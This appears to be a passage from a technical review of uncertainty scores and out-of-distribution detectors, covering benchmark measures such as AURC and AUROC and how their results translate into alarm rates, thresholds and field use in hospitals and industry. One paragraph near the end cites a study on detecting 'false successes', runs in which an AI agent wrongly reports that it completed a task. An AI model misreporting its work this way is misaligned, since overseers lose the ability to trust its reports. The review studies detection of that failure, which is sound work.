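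Classifier B gets four of the same ten inputs wrong, and these are its four most uncertain answers, so its AUROC is a perfect 1. But if each classifier refuses its three most uncertain inputs, B still gets one of the remaining seven wrong, while A has no errors left. A method that changes the classifier can therefore improve AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot.

For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues recommend averaging the remaining error rate over all cut-offs, which gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Lower is better, and A averages about 0.04 and B about 0.11. The choice of measure changed a published result. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class, had a higher AUROC than dropout on CIFAR-100. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was lower (0.067 compared with 0.073).

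### OOD detectors on ordinary errors

Jaeger and colleagues used this measure to compare scores from several research fields whose methods are rarely tested against one another. Their six image collections included wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The results below are for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100, with AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Test images | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
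|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unseen members of known groups | 70.0 | 158 |
| Damaged images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes, house numbers | 456 | 470 |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |

(For the second row, the classifier learned broad groups of classes, with one class of each group left out of training.)

The Mahalanobis distance does worse on every test where the classifier could answer correctly, and leads on only two of the three sets of new classes. The tests on new classes are also close to plain OOD detection, because every image from a new class counts as an error and Jaeger and colleagues removed the images from known classes that the classifier got wrong. They tuned the network separately for each score, so some of the differences between scores may come from the classifier's accuracy rather than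 from how well each score ranks the images.

Across all six collections, no method from the literature consistently beat the highest class probability or its dropout version. These simple scores were best or nearly best on ordinary test images and on unfamiliar-looking images of known classes. Other studies found the same pattern. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection generally did worse at predicting failures. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* (2026) cites evaluations in which elaborate scores rarely beat the simple ones.

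The simple score may be even better than it appeared in older comparisons. When a classifier is very confident, standard 32-bit arithmetic can round its highest probability to exactly 1, which creates ties between answers that should rank differently. With the transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues raised the AUROC for errors from 0.859 to 0.949 just by switching to 64-bit numbers. Rounding may therefore explain part of the lead that some methods have over this baseline.

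### One encoder, two tasks

The highest class probability requires a classifier trained with labels, which a label-free encoder doesn't have. In *Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning*, Ardeshir and Azizan (2022) asked whether the embedding alone could predict errors that a classifier would later make. They tested two label-free scores. The first is the density of training embeddings around the new image's embedding, estimated with a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. The second is how much the embedding moves when the image is cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered. They compared these scores with the entropy of a classifier trained on the embeddings, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes.

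The AUROCs for a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-100 were as follows.

| Task | Density | Movement | Classifier entropy (uses labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting errors on CIFAR-100 | 0.559 | 0.647 | 0.816 |
| Detecting house numbers | 0.810 | 0.365 | 0.761 |
| Detecting bird photographs | 0.598 | 0.783 | 0.775 |
| Detecting CIFAR-10 images | 0.515 | 0.610 | 0.692 |

Density is the best of the three at detecting house numbers but is hardly better than guessing at predicting errors. Movement predicts errors somewhat better, but it usually ranks house numbers as less uncertain than familiar images. Ardeshir and Azizan suggest this happens because the house-number images are so alike that this encoder places them close together, so altering an image barely moves its representation. An operator who chose between the two scores by testing them on house numbers would pick the worse predictor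 of errors.

They conclude that all their scores meaningfully capture how difficult an image is, but an AUROC of 0.559 is weak evidence for that. The evidence is stronger on CIFAR-10, where density reached 0.702, and with an encoder trained on class labels, where movement reached 0.830 on CIFAR-10 and 0.766 on CIFAR-100. In all four settings, the classifier's entropy predicted errors better than either label-free score.

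### Does uncertainty transfer to new data?

Ardeshir and Azizan tested error prediction on the same kind of images the encoder was trained on. A pretrained encoder is more useful if its uncertainty also predicts errors on kinds of data it wasn't trained on. To test this, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) built the *URL* benchmark. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer on ImageNet, then tested them on images of birds, car models and products from online shops.

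The benchmark counts an embedding as wrong if its nearest neighbour among the test images belongs to a different class. It uses this rule because the model was not trained to predict the classes in the new data, so there are no class predictions to mark. The benchmark's measure, R-AUROC, is the chance that a wrong embedding gets a higher uncertainty than a right one.

Kirchhof and colleagues compared eleven estimators and also tested how well each could tell the new images from ImageNet ones. The table ranks them on both tasks, where 1 is best.

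| Estimator and its measure of uncertainty | Errors, ResNet | Foreign images, ResNet | Errors, transformer | Foreign images, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCInfoNCE: spread on the sphere, learned contrastively | 1 | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| nivMF: spread on the sphere, learned with labels | 2 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| ELK: a simpler version of nivMF | 3 | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| Loss prediction: the classifier's expected loss | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
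| Hedged instance embeddings: spread, learned from matching pairs | 5 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Ensemble of output layers | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| InfoNCE: shortness of a contrastive embedding | 7 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Dropout | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| HET-XL: classifier with a spread around each embedding | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| SNGP: classifier with a variance for each class score | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ordinary classifier: entropy | 11 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

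Methods that ranked higher at detecting foreign images tended to rank lower at predicting the model's errors on those images. The correlation between the ranks is −0.57 for the convolutional network and −0.43 for the transformer. Eleven methods are too few to establish that being good at one task makes a method worse at the other, and SNGP did well at both on the transformer. But a method's success at detecting foreign images is no reason to expect it to predict errors on them well.

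Even the best estimators fell well short of an ordinary classifier trained on the new classes, which reached an R-AUROC of 0.68. MCInfoNCE averaged 0.569 on the convolutional network, and loss prediction averaged 0.568 on the transformer. Guessing gives 0.5, so the best transferred uncertainty improved on guessing by less than 40% as much as the classifier did. An ordinary classifier needed about two labelled images per class to match the best transferred uncertainty.

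Good results on ImageNet did not help in choosing a method. Most settings had an R-AUROC above 0.7 on ImageNet, but the rank correlation between those results and results on the new data was only 0.09. The correlation was higher, at 0.54, for how often a model gave a cropped ImageNet picture a higher uncertainty than the full one, which can be measured without labels.

Kirchhof and colleagues did not test the DUM or TaU. The method most similar to the DUM in their benchmark is MCInfoNCE, which is also trained without labels and assigns a spread to each embedding. It ranked first on one network and last on the other, so results from a single encoder may not hold for others.

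They also tested the methods on equal mixtures of ImageNet images and foreign ones. Methods that were better at detecting foreign images mostly ranked higher, because the models made more errors on those images. Detecting foreign images can therefore predict errors fairly well when the two groups' error rates differ greatly, but it does not help find the errors within either group.

### Reliability across many tasks

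An encoder may serve tasks that nobody has thought of yet, so an error on one of them is a narrow test. Park, Julistiono and colleagues, in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, an expanded version of a 2024 conference paper, define the reliability of a representation as the average performance of the models built on it. For an input $x$ and a set of tasks $T$,

$$\mathrm{Reli}(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathrm{Perf}_t(x)$$

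where $\mathrm{Perf}_t(x)$ measures how good the predictions for $x$ are on task $t$, using the best possible output layer for that task. An unusual input can be reliable by this definition, and a familiar one can be unreliable.

Park and colleagues prove that disagreement between an ensemble's embeddings can be a poor guide to uncertainty. Suppose one encoder places a cat at (1, 0) and a dog at (0, 1), and a second encoder swaps the two positions. The two embeddings of the cat are far apart, but an output layer trained on either encoder can recognise the cat perfectly. In their theorem, the disagreement between embeddings can be as large as we like while the predictions on every task remain identical. This is probably why the ensemble of SimCLR encoders did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' tests of TaU.

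They solve this by comparing neighbours instead of coordinates. For each encoder, they find the 100 reference images closest to the new input, then measure how much the encoders' lists overlap. If one encoder's three nearest neighbours are A, B and C and another's are B, C and D, the lists share two of four distinct images, an overlap of 0.5. The input's neighbourhood consistency is the average overlap across all pairs of encoders.

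A second theorem explains why this should work. Suppose that some reference image stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of the input in every encoder. Then the variance of the predictions for the input is at most

$$\left(\sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon+\sigma\right)^2$$

where $L$ limits how quickly a prediction can change as the embedding moves, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predictions for the reference image. A close, stable neighbour with consistent predictions thus guarantees consistent predictions for the input. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are correct, because all the encoders could lead to the same mistake.

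Park and colleagues therefore tested the score against prediction accuracy. They trained ten encoders in each of several settings, using three label-free methods and two network sizes. Each task was to tell two classes apart. The classes came first from the collection used to train the encoders and then from other collections. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure agreement, which is the share of input pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives the range of $\tau$ between each score and reliability, which is based on the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

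| Score | Same collection (12 tests) | Other collections (18 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood consistency | 0.17 to 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Closeness to the nearest reference image | −0.16 to 0.34 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Length of the embedding | 0.02 to 0.33 | −0.01 to 0.18 |
| Agreement between embeddings | −0.19 to 0.11 | −0.18 to 0.02 |

Neighbourhood consistency is the only score that never tends to rate worse predictions as more reliable. The nearest-neighbour distance, a strong baseline for OOD detection, does this in 10 of the 18 tests on other collections. In those 10 tests, inputs farther from the reference images tended to get slightly better predictions. Agreement between embeddings does poorly, as the counter-example suggests.

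But even the best score is weak. A $\tau$ of 0.37 means about 68% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.16 means 58%. On other collections, the length of the embedding did better than neighbourhood consistency in 7 of 18 tests, and it needs neither reference images nor an ensemble.

Training ten encoders also takes a lot of compute. Park and colleagues offer a version that takes less, which adds small random changes to the weights of a single encoder and compares the resulting neighbours. They set the size of the changes without labels by choosing the size at which the training images' scores vary most. With SimCLR on the smaller network and CIFAR-10, this version had a $\tau$ of 0.28, compared with 0.33 for the full ensemble.

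### Using two scores

If unusual inputs and likely errors need different scores, a monitor can use both. Bomatter and Gouk (2026) studied this in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, using recordings of brain activity. One set had recordings from more than 2,300 people, which neurologists had marked as normal or abnormal. Another had recordings from 1,122 people who were healthy or had mild cognitive impairment or dementia. They imitated technical faults by swapping channels, changing the filters or using the wrong sampling rate, so they had the original of every altered recording.

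Scores based on the classifier's outputs mostly failed to detect the altered recordings. Scores from a model of the recordings, trained without labels, did much better, especially when the alterations were severe. But on the two diagnostic tasks, both kinds of score predicted the classifier's accuracy. The errors there came from both altered recordings and difficult ordinary ones, so each kind of score could detect some of them. Bomatter and Gouk recommend combining the two.

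Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, measured how much it helps to combine an OOD score with the classifier's highest class probability on images. Their system answers only if the input passes a cut-off on each. They tested it on mixtures of familiar and foreign images, and counted every accepted foreign image as an error. The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000.

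| Scores used | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 340 | 465 | 252 | 99 |
| Both | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |

The class probability alone beats the Mahalanobis distance alone in every column, even though the mixtures contain OOD images. Adding the distance reduces the average error by 21% on ImageNet with far-OOD images, by 6% with near-OOD images, and by less than 1% on CIFAR-100 with near-OOD images. Adding nearest neighbours instead works slightly better on CIFAR-100, reducing the error by 3% with near-OOD images and 9% with far-OOD images.

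These gains are upper limits, because the measure uses the test data to pick the best pair of cut-offs at each level of coverage, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. In a more realistic test, Li, Sha and colleagues set the cut-offs using CIFAR-10 as the foreign data and then applied them to handwritten digits. Adding a second score, ReAct, to the class probability raised F1 from 24.4 to 26.0. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of familiar images that the system accepts and labels correctly. With cut-offs chosen on the digits themselves, F1 would have risen from 27.2 to 31.9, so about a third of the gain remained when the foreign data was not known in advance.

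## What a benchmark score implies for a deployed monitor

A deployed monitor has to turn its scores into alarms, so whether it can run without human supervision depends on how rare attacks are and how many false alarms the operator can accept, as well as on its AUROC. Wu and Goodman suggest that the DUM's gain on KDD1999, from an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.98, could be the difference between a system that needs human supervision and a fully automated one. But the labels marked logged-in users instead of attacks, and even with attack labels, the AUROC alone would not be enough to support this.

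### From a ranking to a list of alarms

Suppose that a million connections arrive, 1,000 of them are attacks, and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones. To estimate how many attacks the monitor catches, we have to assume something about how the scores are distributed. A common assumption is that normal and anomalous scores follow two bell curves of equal spread, with means $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

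$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the AUROC compares two random scores, and the standard deviation of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either one. An AUROC of 0.98 gives $d=2.90$, and 0.86 gives $d=1.53$.

A cut-off that 1% of normal inputs exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. The share of anomalies above it is $\Phi(d-2.33)$, which is 72% for an AUROC of 0.98 and 21% for 0.86. The false alarms number 1% of 999,000, or 9,990, in both cases. With the better detector, the share of alarms that are real is therefore

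$$\frac{718}{718+9990}\approx 0.07$$

A stricter cut-off improves this share but misses more attacks.

| AUROC | False alarm rate | Attacks caught (of 1,000) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 1% | 212 | 9,990 | 2% |
| 0.98 | 1% | 718 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.86 | 0.1% | 59 | 999 | 6% |
| 0.98 | 0.1% | 426 | 999 | 30% |

The improvement in AUROC from 0.86 to 0.98 more than triples the number of attacks caught for the same number of false alarms. But at the 1% cut-off, a system that blocked every flagged connection without review would disconnect about 14 harmless users for each attack it stopped, and still let 282 attacks through. The detector would need an AUROC of about 0.999 to catch 90% of the attacks with half of its alarms real.

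The same detector looks much better on the benchmark, where 14.4% of the rows count as outliers. At a 1% false alarm rate, 92% of its alarms there would be real. A similar problem affects any precision figure measured on a mix that researchers chose. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* reports a detector that catches 92% of unfamiliar pathology slides when 90% of its alarms are real. If half of the test slides were unfamiliar, that implies a false alarm rate of about 10%. In a laboratory where 1% of slides are unfamiliar, only about 8% of the alarms would be real.

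### What the bell curves hide

Two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.98 can catch very different shares of anomalies at a 1% false alarm rate. A detector catches none if it ranks 2% of normal inputs above every anomaly and the other 98% below every anomaly. It catches 98% if it ranks 98% of anomalies above every normal input and the other 2% below them all. Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes, and a benchmark can show where by reporting the share of anomalies caught at a 1% false alarm rate.

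Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, built a test of this kind from underwater images taken in Daya Bay, near Shenzhen. Recognising plankton there is useful because blooms of some species can clog the cooling-water systems of nuclear power plants. They treated 54 of the data set's 92 categories as normal, 26 as near-OOD (mostly less important kinds of plankton) and 12 as far-OOD (mainly bubbles, particles and body fragments). They also included seven standard collections, such as CIFAR-10 and the house numbers.

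The comparison covered 22 detectors, all on classifiers trained with class labels. ViM performed best overall. It combines the classifier's raw outputs with a measure of how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions of the normal data. The last column of the table applies the bell-curve formula to ViM's AUROC.

| Foreign images | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Bell-curve prediction |
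|---|---|---|---|
| Standard collections | 0.9997 | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Bubbles and particles | 0.976 | 54% | 68% |
| Other plankton | 0.963 | 36% | 58% |

ViM catches far fewer of the out-of-distribution images a plankton camera would encounter than the bell curves predict. This is probably because some normal images are unusual for their class and get high scores. A small group of these hardly affects the AUROC, but it raises the cut-off that 99% of normal images must stay below. The 72% in the earlier calculation may therefore be too high for a real monitor.

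Comparing detectors at a low false-alarm rate instead of by AUROC can also change which one to choose. On the other plankton, two scores computed on the same type of network had almost equal AUROCs, 0.945 for a variant of the Mahalanobis distance and 0.947 for the energy score, which uses the classifier's raw outputs. At 1% false alarms, the Mahalanobis variant caught 12% of the foreign images and the energy score caught 43%. The energy score also caught more than ViM, even though ViM had a higher AUROC. These results somewhat overstate the performance of all the detectors, because Han, He and colleagues chose the best of up to nine networks for each detector by its test results.

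### Setting a threshold and keeping it

An operator who has no anomalies can still choose a false alarm rate by setting the cut-off on a large sample of normal inputs held out from training. If the cut-off is the 99th percentile of 1,000 inputs, only ten score above it, and the true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000 inputs, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. The DUM would need a new cut-off after every retraining, because its objective does not fix the scale of the variances.

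The KDD1999 result is not direct evidence of how well the DUM scores new inputs, because the DUM was trained on the same rows it scored. A live monitor has to score connections that arrive after training, as the DUM did with images. It also has to score them as fast as they arrive, which favours methods that score an input in one pass, like the DUM, or within milliseconds, as ReSCOPED did with prompts.

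A threshold can become wrong when the normal data change. If all normal scores rise by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate in the bell-curve example increases from 1% to 3.4%, or from 10,000 false alarms to about 34,000. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in software that locates objects in images. At a fixed threshold, blur, noise or fog changes both the share of objects the software finds and its false alarm rate.

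Detection rates can also change from one site to another. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real sodium test loop. To imitate cyberattacks, he altered the recorded readings and control signals, for example by making a sensor drift slowly. He fixed the false alarm rate before seeing any results. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and 1% means about 29.

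At the 0.1% rate, the better of two neural networks flagged 100% of the altered moments in the sensor-drift test on the simulator, but only 10% on the real plant. For an artificial instability in a control loop, the figures were 90% and 1%. Neither network flagged more than 12% on the plant for any of the nine kinds of disturbance. Detection rates fell less for classical methods. The best of them flagged every altered moment for six of seven disturbances on the simulator, and for five of the same six on the plant.

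Part of this success comes from choosing the best classical method separately for each disturbance. One of them looks for rapid changes, so it tended to score a sensor frozen at a false value as less anomalous than a healthy one, with an AUROC of about 0.44. Another classical method, which compares the readings with their usual pattern, detected the frozen sensor perfectly. No detector caught an attack that replayed old, normal readings in place of live ones. Blakely set the thresholds on the detectors' training data, so the study does not show whether the promised false alarm rate would hold in later months.

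### One damaged image or a damaged batch

Wu and Goodman came closest to testing a monitor with the DUM's corruption tests. They had in mind a system that alerts its user when a new source of noise affects the incoming data. As a check, they compared two clean sets from each of the three image collections and found no difference, with AUROCs of 0.502 to 0.507.

Across the 45 comparisons of damaged images with clean ones, the AUROC ranged from 0.524 to 0.883, with a median of 0.672. Wu and Goodman give the range as 0.60 to 0.90, but four of the 45 were below 0.60. If scores are normally distributed and the false alarm rate is 1%, a monitor with the median AUROC would catch fewer than 5% of damaged images, and one with the highest would catch 26%. These tests do not measure failure prediction, so we don't know how many of the missed images a classifier would have got wrong.

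The difference in average variance was still significant at the 5% level in 44 of the 45 comparisons. For motion blur on CIFAR-100, the p-value was $2\times10^{-158}$, although the AUROC was only 0.622.

Averaging explains the gap. An AUROC of 0.622 corresponds to a shift of $d=0.44$ standard deviations, which is small compared with the differences between individual images. The average of $n$ independent images varies less, by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so a monitor that checks batch averages with a 1% false alarm rate catches a fully damaged batch with probability

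$$\Phi\left(d\sqrt{n}-2.33\right)$$

The chance of an alarm is 3% for a single image, 17% for a batch of 10, 78% for 50 and 98% for 100. A weak score can therefore be good at detecting a fogged camera lens. But if only one image in a batch of 100 is blurred, the chance of an alarm is 1.1%, barely above the false alarm rate. A batch alarm also doesn't identify which image is blurred. A hospital that wants to hold back one unreadable scan needs a score that works on individual images.

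Batch alarms can also be false. Images from one camera on one evening resemble one another, so a batch of 100 contains less information than the formula assumes, and an unusual but harmless evening can set off an alarm. The false alarm rate can also depend on batch size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew daily batches from a census data set for 30 simulated days without changing the source. The population stability index, a common industry measure that compares histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200, and on none with batches of 300. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, almost never gave a false alarm but missed nearly all the changes Singh introduced. This was a small simulation with default settings, but it shows why an operator should test a monitor on periods without drift as well as on examples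 of drift.

An operator can run both kinds of alarm on the same scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) combines OOD detection on medical images with control charts. Control charts come from manufacturing. They track a measurement over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its usual range.

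### How soon the alarm comes

An alarm is of little use if it comes after the machine has crashed. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured how long detectors took to raise an alarm after a fault began, using a program that had learned by trial and error to land a simulated spacecraft. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights, then introduced nine kinds of fault, with 20 flights for each. Some faults altered only the recorded sensor readings, while others, such as a stuck engine, changed the flight itself. Every fault began at step 166 of 500, and a flight without an alarm was given a delay of 334 steps, the number remaining.

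The table shows four of the detectors. The last column is the false positive rate at 95% detection, counted over single steps.

| Detector | AUROC | Average delay in steps | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 272 | 38% |
| Statistics over a moving window | 0.839 | 49 | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 | 74% |
| Running total of deviations | 0.495 | 146 | 81% |

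The detector with the best AUROC was the slowest of the eight to raise an alarm. Its alarm threshold was the highest score on a set of normal flights, whereas most of the others used a high percentile of normal scores. Faulty steps usually scored higher than normal ones at the same point in the flight, but often not high enough to pass that threshold. A lower threshold would have made the detector faster but caused more false alarms, so the delays depend partly on how each threshold was set. Delay is also misleading without a false alarm rate. The running total ranked steps no better than chance, yet it raised its first alarm sooner than the best-ranking detector.

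Mittag and colleagues also found that comparing steps from different times can inflate AUROC. One detector, which measures how quickly similar flights diverge, had an AUROC of 0.901 when they compared steps before and after the fault. But its scores also tended to rise during normal flights. When they compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal flight, its AUROC fell to 0.539. A monitor for any process that changes over time, such as a machine warming up, needs the same check.

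These results all come from one simulated environment and one trained program, so the ranking of the detectors may not carry over to other machines. The two best detectors also flagged 38% of normal steps when set to detect 95% of anomalies, which would be far too many for a system that shut down at every alarm.

### What an alarm sets in motion

How good a detector has to be depends on what happens after an alarm. *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection* describes a detector trained only on brain scans of healthy people. Its AUROCs for emergency cases were 0.85 and 0.87 on two sets of scans, about the level that Wu and Goodman associate with a need for human supervision. In a simulated emergency department, moving suspicious scans to the front of the queue cut the median wait for a reading from 422.5 to 70.5 seconds.

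A modest score works here because a radiologist still reads every scan, and a false alarm only changes the reading order. AUROC is also a natural measure for a queue. If scans are sorted by score, an AUROC of 0.86 means that an emergency scan waits behind 14% of the non-emergency scans on average, compared with half of them in a random order.

A detector can also assist the person who makes the decision. In *Faster and Better*, four neuroradiologists each read 80 head scans with and without the output of an anomaly detector. With it, they correctly classified 317 of 320 readings as normal or abnormal, up from 309, and took 54.9 seconds per scan instead of 65.1. But half of the scans were abnormal. In a clinic with fewer abnormal scans, a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false, and checking them could use up some of the time saved.

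When people can review only a fixed share of cases, results at that share are more useful than an AUROC. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports such results for a detector trained with labels to find false successes, which are runs where an AI agent wrongly reports success at a task. If people review the 10% of runs with the highest scores, they find 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs they review are false successes. Those figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes. If false successes were ten times rarer and the threshold stayed the same, only about 9% of the runs flagged for review would be false successes.

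### Evidence from routine use

Field studies of anomaly monitors are scarce. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in medicine, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine practice. Blakely notes that simulators and public benchmarks dominate the industrial literature. The available studies either replay old data through a monitor or follow systems rather different from anomaly monitors.

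In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to a field test of embedding-based detection. They installed a monitoring platform at two large British hospital organisations and ran previously taken chest X-rays through it, along with two commercial AI tools that read X-rays. The platform turned each image into an embedding with an existing encoder, reduced the embedding to its main directions, and measured its distance from the overall mean. This measure is similar to the label-free Mahalanobis distance.

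To set the threshold without examples of anomalies, they resampled the images 1,000 times, took the 90th percentile of the distances each time, and used the 95th percentile of those 1,000 values. This rule flags somewhat under 10% of the images used to set it, whatever they show, so the number of flagged images is a poor measure of how many were unusual. It is more useful to know that most of the flagged images had quality problems that staff could correct, which gives the hospital a clear response to an alarm.

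The evidence is still limited. The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the team had extracted the second site's data, so the image results come from only one site. The study did not assess the accuracy of the two AI tools, so it can't show whether they made more mistakes on the flagged X-rays. Some team members work for the company that makes the platform.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) looked back at four AI systems that a large healthcare organisation was using with patients. None of them kept the performance measured before deployment. Missing inputs and delays in the data gave early warning, while measures based on patient outcomes lagged because the outcomes took time to record. Counting missing values is much simpler than learning the uncertainty of an embedding, so to justify its extra complexity, a learned score should detect problems that these counts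 miss.

Better figures on alarm load come from a detector trained with labels. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* describes software that gives a second reading of breast biopsies in routine care. Between March 2020 and June 2021, the software processed 5,954 cases and raised an alert for invasive cancer in 272 that a pathologist had first diagnosed as benign. That is about 6% of the benign cases, compared with 1% in the earlier calculation, but it left pathologists only about 17 cases a month to review.
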